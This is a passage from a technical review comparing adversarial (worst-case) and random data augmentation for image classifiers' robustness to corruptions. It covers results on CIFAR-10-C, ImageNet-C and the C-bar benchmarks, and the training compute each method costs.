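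RLAT finds all the changes in one gradient step. It passes the image through the network, computes the gradient $g_l$ of the loss with respect to each chosen layer's output, and sets

$$\tilde\delta_l = \epsilon_l\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|_2}$$

If the loss is approximately linear in these changes, they raise it by $\sum_l \epsilon_l\|g_l\|_2$, the largest increase the limits allow. The network then processes the image again with all the changes added, and training reduces the resulting loss.

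In their ResNet-18, Kireev and colleagues perturbed the input, the output of the first convolution and the outputs of the four groups of residual blocks. They limited the perturbation at layer $l$ to $\epsilon_l = \frac{1}{l}\frac{d_l}{d_{in}}\epsilon$, where $d_l$ is the number of values in the layer and $d_{in}$ the number in the image. For example, a layer with $l=2$ and 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has 65,536 values and the image has 3,072, so the layer's limit is about 10.7 times $\epsilon$.

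They chose this rule, which replaces the weights that LPIPS learned from human judgements, because it worked better than the alternatives they tried. RLAT also replaces LPIPS's fixed network with the classifier itself. RLAT is therefore only loosely related to perceptual distance, although it made networks more robust than $\ell_2$ adversarial training did to an attack that used the ordinary LPIPS distance.

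### Results with random augmentation

Each cell gives accuracy without and then with RLAT, for a ResNet-18. The DeepAugment images came from the CAE network only.

| Dataset | Other augmentation | Corruption accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 74.6% → 84.1% | 95.1% → 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepAugment | 85.3% → 87.8% | 94.1% → 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | 86.6% → 88.5% | 95.0% → 94.8% |
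| CIFAR-10 | AugMix with consistency loss | 88.6% → 89.6% | 95.0% → 94.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | None | 47.5% → 48.8% | 86.6% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | AugMix | 52.3% → 54.8% | 86.7% → 86.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | AugMix with consistency loss | 59.3% → 61.1% | 88.4% → 87.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | Stylised images | 53.7% → 54.3% | 86.6% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | ANT 3x3 | 57.7% → 58.3% | 85.9% → 85.3% |

RLAT improves corruption accuracy in every row but usually lowers clean accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10-C, it adds 9.5 points to standard training but only 1.0 to AugMix with the consistency loss. For AugMix without that loss, Kireev and colleagues also give a score of 86.9% in a breakdown by severity, which would reduce RLAT's gain to 1.6 points. But RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists 86.60%.

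The consistency loss alone raises AugMix's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 2.0 points, about the same as RLAT's 1.9. Together they raise it by 3.0 points, so their benefits partly overlap. On ImageNet-100-C, the consistency loss adds 7.0 points, while RLAT adds 2.5. The consistency loss is therefore the better first addition for anyone using AugMix without it.

Most of RLAT's gain over AugMix can be achieved without attacking the network's inner layers. Adding ordinary pixel attacks to AugMix raised its CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 86.6% to 87.8% when the change to each pixel was limited, and to 88.3% when the total size of the change was limited. RLAT reached 88.5%. With the consistency loss, both kinds of pixel attack reached 89.0%, and RLAT's advantage over them was somewhat larger.

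RLAT also made the networks' confidence more reliable. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Adding RLAT to AugMix lowered this error on CIFAR-10-C from 6.9% to 4.5% without the consistency loss and from 6.5% to 5.4% with it.

### Tuning and repeated runs

Kireev and colleagues tuned the attack size separately for each method and combination, using the 15 test corruptions. For most methods, they widened the range of sizes until the best one fell inside it. With DeepAugment they tried 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05, so the best value must have been 0.02. For RLAT alone, it was at least 0.08. Random augmentation seems to work best with a much weaker attack, which is another reason to doubt that an attack tuned for standard training would suit AugMix.

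This tuning slightly favours the combinations. The result for RLAT with AugMix is the best of six runs on the test corruptions, while no search is reported for AugMix alone. Three runs of RLAT alone on CIFAR-10 averaged 84.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the combinations vary by the same amount, picking the best of six equally good settings would add about 0.25 points by luck, which is too little to explain a gain of 1.0 or 1.9 points.

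As a check, Kireev and colleagues chose the attack size again using the benchmark's four extra corruptions. The sizes for RLAT and $\ell_2$ training stayed the same on both datasets. For $\ell_\infty$ training, which limits how much each pixel can change, thechosen size was different on ImageNet-100, but test accuracy was the same. This is reassuring, but two of the extra corruptions, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble test corruptions, and the check didn't cover the combinations with AugMix.

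The combinations and the ImageNet-100 experiments were each run only once. The gains over AugMix look too large to be chance, but the 0.6-point gains over ANT and stylised images and RLAT's 0.2-point lead over $\ell_2$ attacks when both use AugMix are less certain.

### AdvProp: separate normalisation for attacked images

AdvProp, by Xie and colleagues, also adds small adversarial perturbations to random augmentation. It trains on both the clean and perturbed versions of each batch, and uses separate normalisation layers for the perturbed images.

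The random part is AutoAugment, which applies operations such as rotation and shearing under a policy tuned in advance. Adding attacks lowered ImageNet-C mCE by 2.1 to 7.0 points across all eight sizes of EfficientNet. For EfficientNet-B6, mCE fell from 60.6 to 55.8 with shared normalisation layers and to 53.6 with separate ones, so the attacks brought most of the gain even without separate layers. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution* (Croce, 2023) notes that Pyramid-AT, which uses a different attack, gets similar results with vision transformers.

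Small networks again did better with weaker attacks. EfficientNet-B0 had its highest clean accuracy, 77.6%, when perturbations were limited to 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and 77.1% with a limit of 4. The much larger B7 did slightly better with a limit of 4 (85.2%) than with 1 (85.0%). Separate normalisation also matters more for some architectures. With a limit of 4, attacks lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 3.2 points with shared normalisation layers but raised it by 0.4 points with separate ones.

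AdvProp needs a lot of computation to achieve this. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a later attempt to reduce that computation, found that limiting AdvProp to the amount used in ordinary training severely reduced its accuracy.

On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues measured 82.9% accuracy for AdvProp, barely above the 82.7% they got from training on the same kind of attack with shared normalisation. Clean accuracy improved more, from 93.3% to 94.7%. None of the networks in the next table used AugMix or DeepAugment, and the table's last two columns average the scores for individual corruptions.

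| Training | Clean images | CIFAR-10-C | Three noise types | Other 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 80.1% |
| $\ell_2$ attacks | 93.6% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| AdvProp | 94.7% | 82.9% | 76.9% | 84.8% |

The three noise types account for about two thirds of RLAT's gain over standard training and nearly all of its lead over training with $\ell_2$ attacks. AdvProp does best on the other 12 types. Its individual scores average 83.2% instead of the reported 82.9%, so one of them may be wrong, but AdvProp would still score at least 84.4% on those 12 types after a correction.

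AdvProp's advantage comes largely from fog and contrast, where small attacks reduce accuracy the most. Accuracy on fog is 88.5% with standard training, 88.2% with AdvProp and 76.7% with RLAT. Accuracy on contrast is 76.4%, 68.6% and 62.6%, respectively. Separate normalisation might therefore also help when attacks are applied after AugMix, but Kireev and colleagues did not test that combination.

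### Would random noise do as well?

AugMix doesn't train on noise, so RLAT may improve it mainly by making up for that omission. Random noise could do the same without an adversarial search, but it would have to be much stronger. An $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.1 changes a typical pixel value by less than half a brightness level, and random noise that weak would have almost no effect. Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to half of the training images. This beat RLAT on CIFAR-10-C by 0.9 points, helped by the overlap with the noise corruptions in that benchmark.

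Kireev and colleagues don't report the most useful control, which would be AugMix with tuned Gaussian noise, scored on the 12 corruptions outside the noise group. Other random additions have brought gains similar to RLAT's. With the consistency loss, for example, the random waves of Soklaski and colleagues improved AugMix on CIFAR-10-C by as much as RLAT did, though on a different network.

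## Do the gains hold against newer random augmentations and on other corruptions?

Most worst-case methods were tested against AugMix (2019) or DeepAugment (2020), and newer random methods are harder to beat. A separate problem is that an augmentation can score well on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C simply by producing images that look like the 15 corruptions in those benchmarks.

### PRIME

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, replaced AugMix's hand-picked operations with three broad families of random change. Spectral changes pass the image through a random 3 by 3 filter, which alters its fine detail. Spatial changes warp it smoothly, as if it were printed on rubber with the edges pinned down. Colour changes replace each pixel value $x$, on a 0–1 scale, with

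$$\gamma(x) = x + \sum_{n=0}^{K} \beta_n \sin(\pi n x)$$

where the $\beta_n$ are random numbers and $K$ sets how wavy the curve can be.

Within each family, PRIME uses the distribution with the highest entropy for a given average strength and smoothness, so it favours no particular change beyond what those limits require. For the filters, it therefore draws every entry independently from a normal distribution. Modas and colleagues set the maximum strengths by eye, choosing the strongest distortions that left the objects recognisable.

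PRIME then builds three chains of up to three changes each and blends them with the original, much as AugMix does. But it draws the weights of all four images together, so the original makes up a quarter of the result on average, compared with half in AugMix. AugMax's search can also reduce the original's share, so PRIME gets some of the same effect from random sampling, without a search.

PRIME greatly improves accuracy on noise, although it follows the benchmark's rules and adds no noise to its training images. On ImageNet-100-C, colour changes alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the noise group from 27.3% to 67.4%. This may be because the colour changes turn faint variations in a smooth area into visible grain. In the formula, $n$ can be as high as 500 on ImageNet, and at $n = 128$, two neighbouring pixels that differ by one brightness level out of 255 are already a quarter of a cycle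 apart on the sine curve.

The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in percent. The ANT scores come from Rusak and colleagues, and the last column is the average over the other 12 corruptions.

| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Without the noise group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| ANT 1x1 | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.6 | 51.8 |
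| PRIME | 77.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5 | 59.9 | 58.1 |

PRIME leads AugMix by 6.7 points, but about two thirds of that lead comes from noise corruptions. When both methods also use DeepAugment, which already helps a lot with noise, PRIME's lead on the other corruptions is only 0.4 points. These comparisons slightly disadvantage PRIME, because Modas and colleagues trained it on ImageNet without the consistency loss that AugMix uses.

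ANT still does better than PRIME on noise (about 65% against 61%), but trails it by 5.7 points on everything else. The comparison is reasonable because both methods start from a network already trained on clean images, although the rest of the training differs.

### PRIME against AugMax and RLAT

Modas and colleagues mention AugMax and AdversarialAugment only as related work. The closest thing to a direct comparison is in Vaish and colleagues' work on AFA, which gives scores for ResNet-18s.

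| Test | AugMix | AugMax | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C accuracy | 86.48% | 90.36% | 89.81% |
| CIFAR-100-C accuracy | 61.61% | 65.75% | 66.16% |
| ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | 87.1 | 80.6 | 72.0 |

AugMax and PRIME perform about equally on the CIFAR sets. On ImageNet-C, PRIME is 8.6 points better, with almost the same clean accuracy (66.0% against 66.5% for AugMax).

Much of the ImageNet-C gap may come from the consistency loss, which AugMax used here and PRIME did not. For the same network, dropping that loss lowered the mCE of AugMix with AFA by 5.4 points. On CIFAR-100, however, the loss seems to help. Modas and colleagues trained PRIME with it and reached 68.2% on CIFAR-100-C, higher than both scores in the table, although their AugMix baseline was also stronger, at 64.9%. A fair test would train AugMax and PRIME with the same loss and the same normalisation layers, which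 neither group did.

RLAT, the adversarial method that perturbs a network's inner layers, can also be roughly compared with PRIME. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100-C, Kireev and colleagues raised AugMix's accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1% by adding RLAT. On the same test and type of network, Modas and colleagues measured 60.7% for AugMix and 71.6% for PRIME, all with the consistency loss. Replacing AugMix's random operations with PRIME's thus brought a much larger gain than adding RLAT, even outside the noise group, where PRIME led AugMix by 4.7 points. However, PRIME's clean accuracy was lower, at 85.9% compared with 88.7% for AugMix.

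Making PRIME's changes stronger helps only up to a point. Modas and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10, multiplying the strengths of all the changes by factors from 0.001 to 100. Accuracy on corrupted images peaked at a factor of about 0.2 and then fell slightly, along with accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet-100, the peak was near the default strength. An adversary that always chose stronger changes would have made these networks worse.

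### TrivialAugment

*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) applies one randomly chosen operation to each image, at one of 31 strengths, also chosen at random. It doesn't combine operations, blend images or require tuning. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lists its 14 operations, which are mostly rotations, shears, shifts and changes of colour or contrast. One operation leaves the image unchanged.

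Müller and Hutter compared it with Adversarial AutoAugment, a worst-case method that learns which operations to use. Adversarial AutoAugment makes eight copies of every batch and alters each copy with a different policy. After each epoch, it shifts towards the policies that gave the lowest training accuracy. Müller and Hutter used the same eight-copy set-up with random operations and averaged five runs.

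| Clean test accuracy | Adversarial AutoAugment | TrivialAugment |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 98.10% | 98.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake | 98.15% | 98.12% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 84.51% | 84.62% |
| CIFAR-100, Shake-Shake | 85.90% | 86.02% |

None of the differences exceeds the uncertainty of the averages, so the learned policy brought no visible benefit on clean images. The comparison is not exact, because TrivialAugment also used a wider range of augmentation strengths. Müller and Hutter did not test corrupted images.

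In Vaish and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments on ImageNet-C, TrivialAugment scored an mCE of 80.1, about the same as AugMax's 80.6. But TrivialAugment's brightness and contrast changes overlap with two of the test corruptions, and the benchmark's rules don't allow this overlap.

Strong random operations sometimes make the object in a picture unrecognizable. Lowering the confidence of the training label as the distortion gets stronger might help. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues tried several versions of this with TrivialAugment and found no gain larger than the variation between runs. The most aggressive version lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 87.1% to 85.4%. Unrecognizable images are evidently not a serious problem at the rate TrivialAugment produces them, though a search for worst-case augmentations would produce more.

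### Measuring resemblance

Mintun and colleagues developed a way to measure how closely an augmentation resembles a test corruption. They describe any alteration $t$ by its average effect on the last hidden layer $\hat f$ of an ordinary classifier:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

They then draw a large sample $A$ of augmentations and find the one closest to the average version of the corruption $c$:

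$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a\in A}\;\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

Mintun and colleagues define the minimal sample distance as the distance from a corruption to the closest sampled augmentation, measured in a network layer. Suppose the layer has only two values, the corruption is at (3, 0), and three sampled augmentations are at (0, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 1). The minimal sample distance is 1, which is the distance to the third augmentation. The distance to the average augmentation is 2.6. Mintun and colleagues use the minimum because networks can learn from rare examples, so one close match can matter more than many distant ones.

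To test the measure, they trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of the 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions. AugMix contains neither noise nor blur, but it can produce images that resemble them. Solarising an image inserts bright pixels, a little like impulse noise, and blending an image with shifted copies of itself looks like motion blur.

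PRIME seems to benefit from the same effect. Modas and colleagues made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance from each corrupted version to the closest altered one, using the features of a separately trained network. The average distance was 0.025 for the unaltered photographs, 0.017 for AugMix and 0.008 for PRIME. PRIME's advantage on ImageNet-C may therefore come partly from matching the benchmark more closely, even though its designers followed the rule against training on the test corruptions.

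### The C-bar benchmarks

To find out how much of each method's gain depends on resemblance, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar, the set of ten dissimilar corruptions on which ANT's gains shrank, and a CIFAR-10 counterpart, CIFAR-10-C-bar. The candidate corruptions included warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that hide parts of the image. They fixed the selection method before they looked at how any special augmentation performed, so they didn't choose corruptions to make particular methods fail.

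The table shows how far each augmentation lowered a ResNet-50's error below that of standard training, in percentage points.

| Augmentation | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT 3x3 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

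All the gains shrink. AugMix and DeepAugment keep nearly 60% of theirs, ANT keeps about 40%, and patches of noise keep about an eighth. The DeepAugment and ANT networks came from other groups, so small differences between rows mean little.

CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern. Error rose from 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C to 16.0% on CIFAR-10-C-bar with AugMix, and from 17.0% to 23.8% with noise in patches, while it stayed at 27% with standard training. The new corruptions are not harder for robust networks in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from architecture or extra training data. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and none did more than 1.1 points worse.

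An average over ten corruptions can hide large differences between them. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about two on "inverse sparkles."

PRIME's gains hold fairly well on other corruptions. Modas and colleagues measured a gain over standard training of 15.8 points on ImageNet-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. PRIME's lead over AugMix shrank from 6.7 points on ImageNet-C to 3.1 on ImageNet-C-bar, which is close to its lead on ImageNet-C without the noise corruptions.

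AFA, the method that adds random waves, lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by 8.7 points on ImageNet-C and 10.0 on ImageNet-C-bar, so its whole gain carried over. ImageNet-C-bar was built to be unlike ImageNet-C, but two of its ten corruptions, single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves, are wave patterns and so resemble AFA's augmentation.

### Can a search find new kinds of change?

If resemblance matters as much as these results suggest, an adversary should help most when it produces useful changes that random augmentation never would. AugMax can't do this, since it only makes some of AugMix's mixtures more common, and examples often suffice even when they are rare.

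ANT and AdversarialAugment have more freedom, but ANT still generates only noise, which fits its narrow gains on ImageNet-C-bar. AdversarialAugment could in principle produce changes that nobody listed in advance, yet its small gain over the combined random methods on CIFAR-10-C came entirely from pixelation.

ANT appears to be the only worst-case method covered here with published scores on the C-bar sets. Testing AugMax and AugMix on CIFAR-10-C-bar with the same normalisation layers would be informative and fairly simple. If AugMax kept its lead of about one point, its search would be doing more than fitting the original benchmark.

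The evidence is clearer that adding another family of random changes helps. When Modas and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100 without the consistency loss, spectral changes alone gave 64.1% corruption accuracy, colour changes 59.9% and spatial changes 53.8%, compared with 49.7% for standard training. All three together gave 68.8%. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding a few augmentations similar to the test corruptions helped much more than adding many dissimilar ones hurt. A designer who is unsure what the test will contain can therefore add variety with little risk to accuracy.

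### Results in 2025 and 2026

The best CIFAR-10-C result here is 93.54%, from Siedel and colleagues in December 2025. Their training adds a million images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator) and restyles some of the real and generated images as paintings. It also uses TrivialAugment, random erasing, which covers part of the image, and types of noise that differ from those in the test set. None of these steps searches for high loss.

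| Training | Network | Outside images or networks | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMax | WRN40-2 | none | 90.67% |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | WRN-28-4 | none | 91.71% |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdversarialAugment | ResNet-50 | image-to-image networks | 92.17% |
| NoisyMix, 600 epochs | WRN-28-4 | none | 92.80% |
| Generated and stylised images with random augmentation, 600 epochs | WRN-28-4 | a million generated images, a style network | 93.54% |

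The only worst-case method above 92% gains little from its search, since AugMix and DeepAugment reached 92.01% without it. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency loss with noise and blending between different training images, without an adversary. The networks and training lengths differ, so the table can't rank the methods precisely, but it shows that random augmentations used together can score higher than AugMax without extra data.

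The generated and stylised images help more on harder datasets. In the shorter training runs, adding them to TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise raised accuracy from 91.7% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10-C, but from 40.3% to 48.4% on Tiny ImageNet-C. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for each of these settings, which slightly inflates all the scores. On CIFAR-10-C-bar, their longest-trained network reached 88.4%, five points below its score on the original corruptions.

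According to Siedel and colleagues, the leading networks for common corruptions on RobustBench use only rule-based augmentation, with NoisyMix first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The order at the top can be fragile. In May 2022, RobustBench stopped resizing ImageNet-C images that were already the right size, and this correction alone changed the order of its top two ImageNet entries. That month it also added ImageNet-3DCC, a set of more realistic corruptions based on 3D scenes, partly because existing models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C, but it still ranked networks by their ImageNet-C scores.

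Architecture and training data affect error on ImageNet-C so much that we would learn little about augmentation from the best score alone. Mintun and colleagues tested a large ResNeXt pretrained on weakly labelled images, which had an error of 38.1%, compared with 41.0% for a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, improved ImageNet-C scores without an adversary or a new augmentation. Early in training, they keep the half of the filters in the network's first layers whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted. They replace the rest with flipped and shuffled copies of the kept filters, then continue training as usual. The table gives mCE before and after this step.

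| Network and training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, TrivialAugment | 70.3 → 67.7 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern recipe | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |

The modern recipe, which uses stronger augmentation and better optimisation, improves the ResNet-50 by about ten points before the new step is added. With AugMix or TrivialAugment, the new step no longer improves results on ImageNet-C-bar, so poor transfer to other corruptions is not unique to augmentation. Clean accuracy falls by about one point in most rows.

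Yang and colleagues also list a worst-case method from 2022, discrete adversarial training, which attacks images after converting them into entries from a learned codebook. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 41.1%. Yang and colleagues' own method reached 42.7% without strong augmentation, and PRIME reached 55.0%, although these scores come from different training set-ups.

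The strongest evidence for adversarial augmentation comes from transformers. Liu and colleagues trained a Swin-Base network with AdvWavAug, the wavelet search, and it has an mCE of 44.9. This is lower than any ConvNeXt-Base or PRIME score above, but the result still lacks a random control. Widely used recipes rely on random methods instead. Siedel and colleagues note that the top image classifiers distributed with PyTorch, a popular software library, use TrivialAugment, random erasing and two methods that blend training images.

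Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) claim record robustness in *AR2*, reporting much lower errors than AugMix on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. But they train a separate network for each corruption, on images with that corruption, so their scores don't measure robustness to corruptions absent from training.

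## Do these methods beat random augmentation at equal compute?

None of the main papers on worst-case augmentation compares its accuracy on corrupted images with that of random augmentation given equal training compute. Most train both methods for the same number of epochs (passes through the training set), although searching for the worst case adds compute to each epoch. The published compute figures show roughly how large the mismatch is, and a few results come close to an equal-compute comparison.

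### Counting the cost

Training consists mostly of forward passes, which turn an image into a prediction, and backward passes, which compute gradients. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, because each layer needs one gradient for its input and another for its weights. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, a standard training step takes about three units per image.

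| Training step | Forward passes | Backward passes | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Worst of four random copies | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| One-step attack, such as RLAT | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Average over four random copies | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Five gradient-search steps and the update | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| AugMax with five search steps | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Keeping the worst of four copies takes half as much compute as averaging over all four, because only the chosen copy needs a backward pass. Gong and colleagues make this point in favour of MaxUp, their worst-of-several method. AugMax uses more compute than an ordinary five-step search because its consistency loss compares three images (the original, a random AugMix image and the worst-case image). With three images, the update alone takes nine units.

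These numbers depend on the implementation. Worst-of-four rises to seven units if the program runs the chosen copy through the network again. A five-step search falls from 18 units to about 13 if the program doesn't compute weight gradients during the search, which doesn't use them.

The count also leaves out passes through the second network that some methods run. It doesn't include memory use either, and a method that fills the processor's memory has to work on fewer images at a time. Loading and altering images takes time too, usually on a different processor, so running time doesn't rise in proportion to the number of passes.

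### Reported running times

The times below are per epoch for ImageNet and per full training run for the other datasets. Each ratio compares a method with standard training on the same hardware.

| Method | Network and data | Standard training | With the method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 2,669 s | 3,622 s | 1.4 |
| AugMax | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 2,669 s | 5,264 s | 2.0 |
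| Ordinary adversarial training | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 2,669 s | 37,162 s | 13.9 |
| MaxUp | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.6 h | 5.2 h | 1.4 |
| Small pixel attacks | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.8 h | 1.3 h | 1.6 |
| RLAT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.8 h | 1.8 h | 2.3 |
| RLAT | ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | 3.9 h | 6.2 h | 1.6 |
| Fast PAT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.8 h | 9.4 h | 11.8 |

The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, the MaxUp row from Gong and colleagues, and the rest from Kireev and colleagues. Fast PAT is an earlier method that searches for the worst image within a perceptual distance. RLAT simplifies this problem.

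A search that uses more compute doesn't always work better. Fast PAT took five times as long as RLAT but reached only 80.6% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with RLAT's 84.1%. Gong and colleagues also sped up MaxUp by choosing the worst copy using images shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels. An ImageNet epoch then took 4.4 hours instead of 5.2, and clean accuracy stayed at 78.9%.

AugMax shows the same pattern. It reached 90.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with at most five search steps and 90.67% with ten, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Letting the search continue until the network had made three mistakes, instead of stopping at the first, lowered accuracy to 90.21%.

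### Two estimates for AugMax

AugMax takes 1.45 times as long to run as AugMix. Vaish and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead. By their count, AugMax uses eight times as many as standard training and AugMix uses three times as many, a ratio of 2.7. Their figures match the unit counts above exactly.

Early stopping explains part of the difference. The count of eight assumes that every image uses all five search steps. An image may need only one, so the true count is between four and eight times standard training, or 1.3 to 2.7 times AugMix. A ResNet-18 misclassifies about a third of clean ImageNet photographs even after training, so many searches probably end early.

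AugMix needs three times as many passes as standard training but takes only 1.36 times as long, partly because of data loading. A ResNet-18 is small enough that reading and preparing the photographs may take most of the time. A larger network or faster storage would bring the ratio of running times closer to the ratio of operations.

If each epoch takes a fixed amount of time plus a set amount per pass, the times for standard training and AugMix imply about 2,190 fixed seconds and 480 seconds per pass. AugMax's time then corresponds to about 6.4 passes, which would mean an average of 3.4 search steps per image. That is plausible with early stopping.

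But the same calculation greatly underestimates the time for ordinary adversarial training. A ten-step attack needs 11 passes, which should take about two hours per epoch, but the reported time is over ten hours. The implementations may have differed in ways that affect speed, so the figure of 1.45 is uncertain.

Both estimates can still help plan a comparison. Wang and colleagues trained AugMix and AugMax on ImageNet for 90 epochs each. AugMix could have trained for about 131 epochs in the time AugMax took, or for 240 epochs with the same number of operations and no early stopping.

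### Second networks and memory

AdversarialAugment has to run an image-to-image network as well as the classifier. Calian and colleagues compare how the cost of one training step grows with the number of search steps, $M$:

| Method | Passes through the classifier | Passes through a second network |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | $O(1)$ | none |
| DeepAugment | $O(1)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Ordinary adversarial training | $O(M)$ | none |
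| AdversarialAugment | $O(M)$ | $O(M)$ |
| Perceptual adversarial training | $O(M \cdot S)$ | $O(M \cdot S)$ |

$O(M)$ means the cost grows in proportion to $M$, and $O(1)$ means it doesn't depend on $M$. The notation omits constant factors, so AugMix is $O(1)$ even though its consistency loss triples the number of passes. $S$ is the number of penalty weights that perceptual adversarial training tries, five by default.

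AdversarialAugment takes ten search steps on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet before each update, so it needs 11 and 4 times as many classifier passes as standard training. Each search step also needs a forward and backward pass through the image-to-image network, and producing the final image takes one more forward pass. Calian and colleagues give no running times, so the total is unknown. The image-to-image network has few weights, but it may still be slow, since a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image. DeepAugment avoids this repeated computation by storing its distorted images.

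AdversarialAugment also uses a lot of memory, because the search finds a separate set of weight changes for each image. The changes for EDSR, the sharpening network, take up 5.5 megabytes per image, or about 22 gigabytes for an ImageNet batch of 4,096. To avoid storing them all at once, Calian and colleagues run the search on eight images at a time on each processor for CIFAR-10, and one at a time for ImageNet. This uses the processors less efficiently, so the method probably takes longer than you would expect from the number of passes.

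Memory is not AugMax's main problem. Vaish and colleagues found that AugMax used 2.35 times as much memory as standard training, less than AugMix (2.66 times) and PRIME (2.50 times). Its search steps run one after another, so they can reuse the same memory.

### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the benefit of a search, a comparison should meet three conditions.

- **Equal compute.** The random method gets the compute that the search would have used. It can spend this on longer training, more augmented copies of each image or a larger network.
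- **The same normalisation and loss.** If the worst-case method has special layers or a consistency loss, the random method has them too.
- **Equal tuning.** Both methods get the same number of trial runs, and nobody chooses settings by looking at the test corruptions.

| Worst-case method | Equal compute? | Same normalisation and loss? | Equal tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMax | No, same epochs | Same layers in one experiment, but the usual losses differ | No, AugMax's settings compared on CIFAR-10-C |
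| AdversarialAugment | No, same epochs | Yes | Unclear, several search procedures tried |
| ANT | No, the generator adds cost | Yes | Close, nine strengths tried for random noise |
| RLAT with AugMix | No, same epochs | Yes | No, six attack sizes tried on the test corruptions |
| MaxUp | No, same epochs or extra ones | Yes | No, several numbers of copies compared on test images |
| AdvWavAug | No, the search adds cost | Same layers | No, the random noise was almost invisible |

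None of the six meets the first condition. ANT comes closest on tuning, and its adversary gave little improvement over well-tuned Gaussian noise on corruptions other than noise.

Some of MaxUp's 0.3-point gain in clean ImageNet accuracy may come from extra training. Gong and colleagues took fully trained networks and trained them with MaxUp for another 20 epochs, but they report no network that had 20 more epochs of CutMix, the random augmentation they compare against.

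Tuning can also take more compute than the final training run. In experiments on certified accuracy, Gong and colleagues trained 20 networks to tune MaxUp, while the earlier gradient-based method had needed more than 150. A random search can therefore take less compute both to run and to tune.

AdversarialAugment's search takes so much compute that Calian and colleagues trained every method on shrunken ImageNet images, which may have weakened the random baseline too. Full resolution would have taken about three times as much compute per pass, which is less than the fourfold increase in classifier passes from the search.

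So the random combination of DeepAugment and AugMix could have trained a network at full resolution with less compute than AdversarialAugment used at low resolution. It scored much better in the original full-resolution experiments, which suggests that full-resolution training would have been a better use of the compute, although the original network may have trained for longer and differed in other ways.

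### Does longer random training help?

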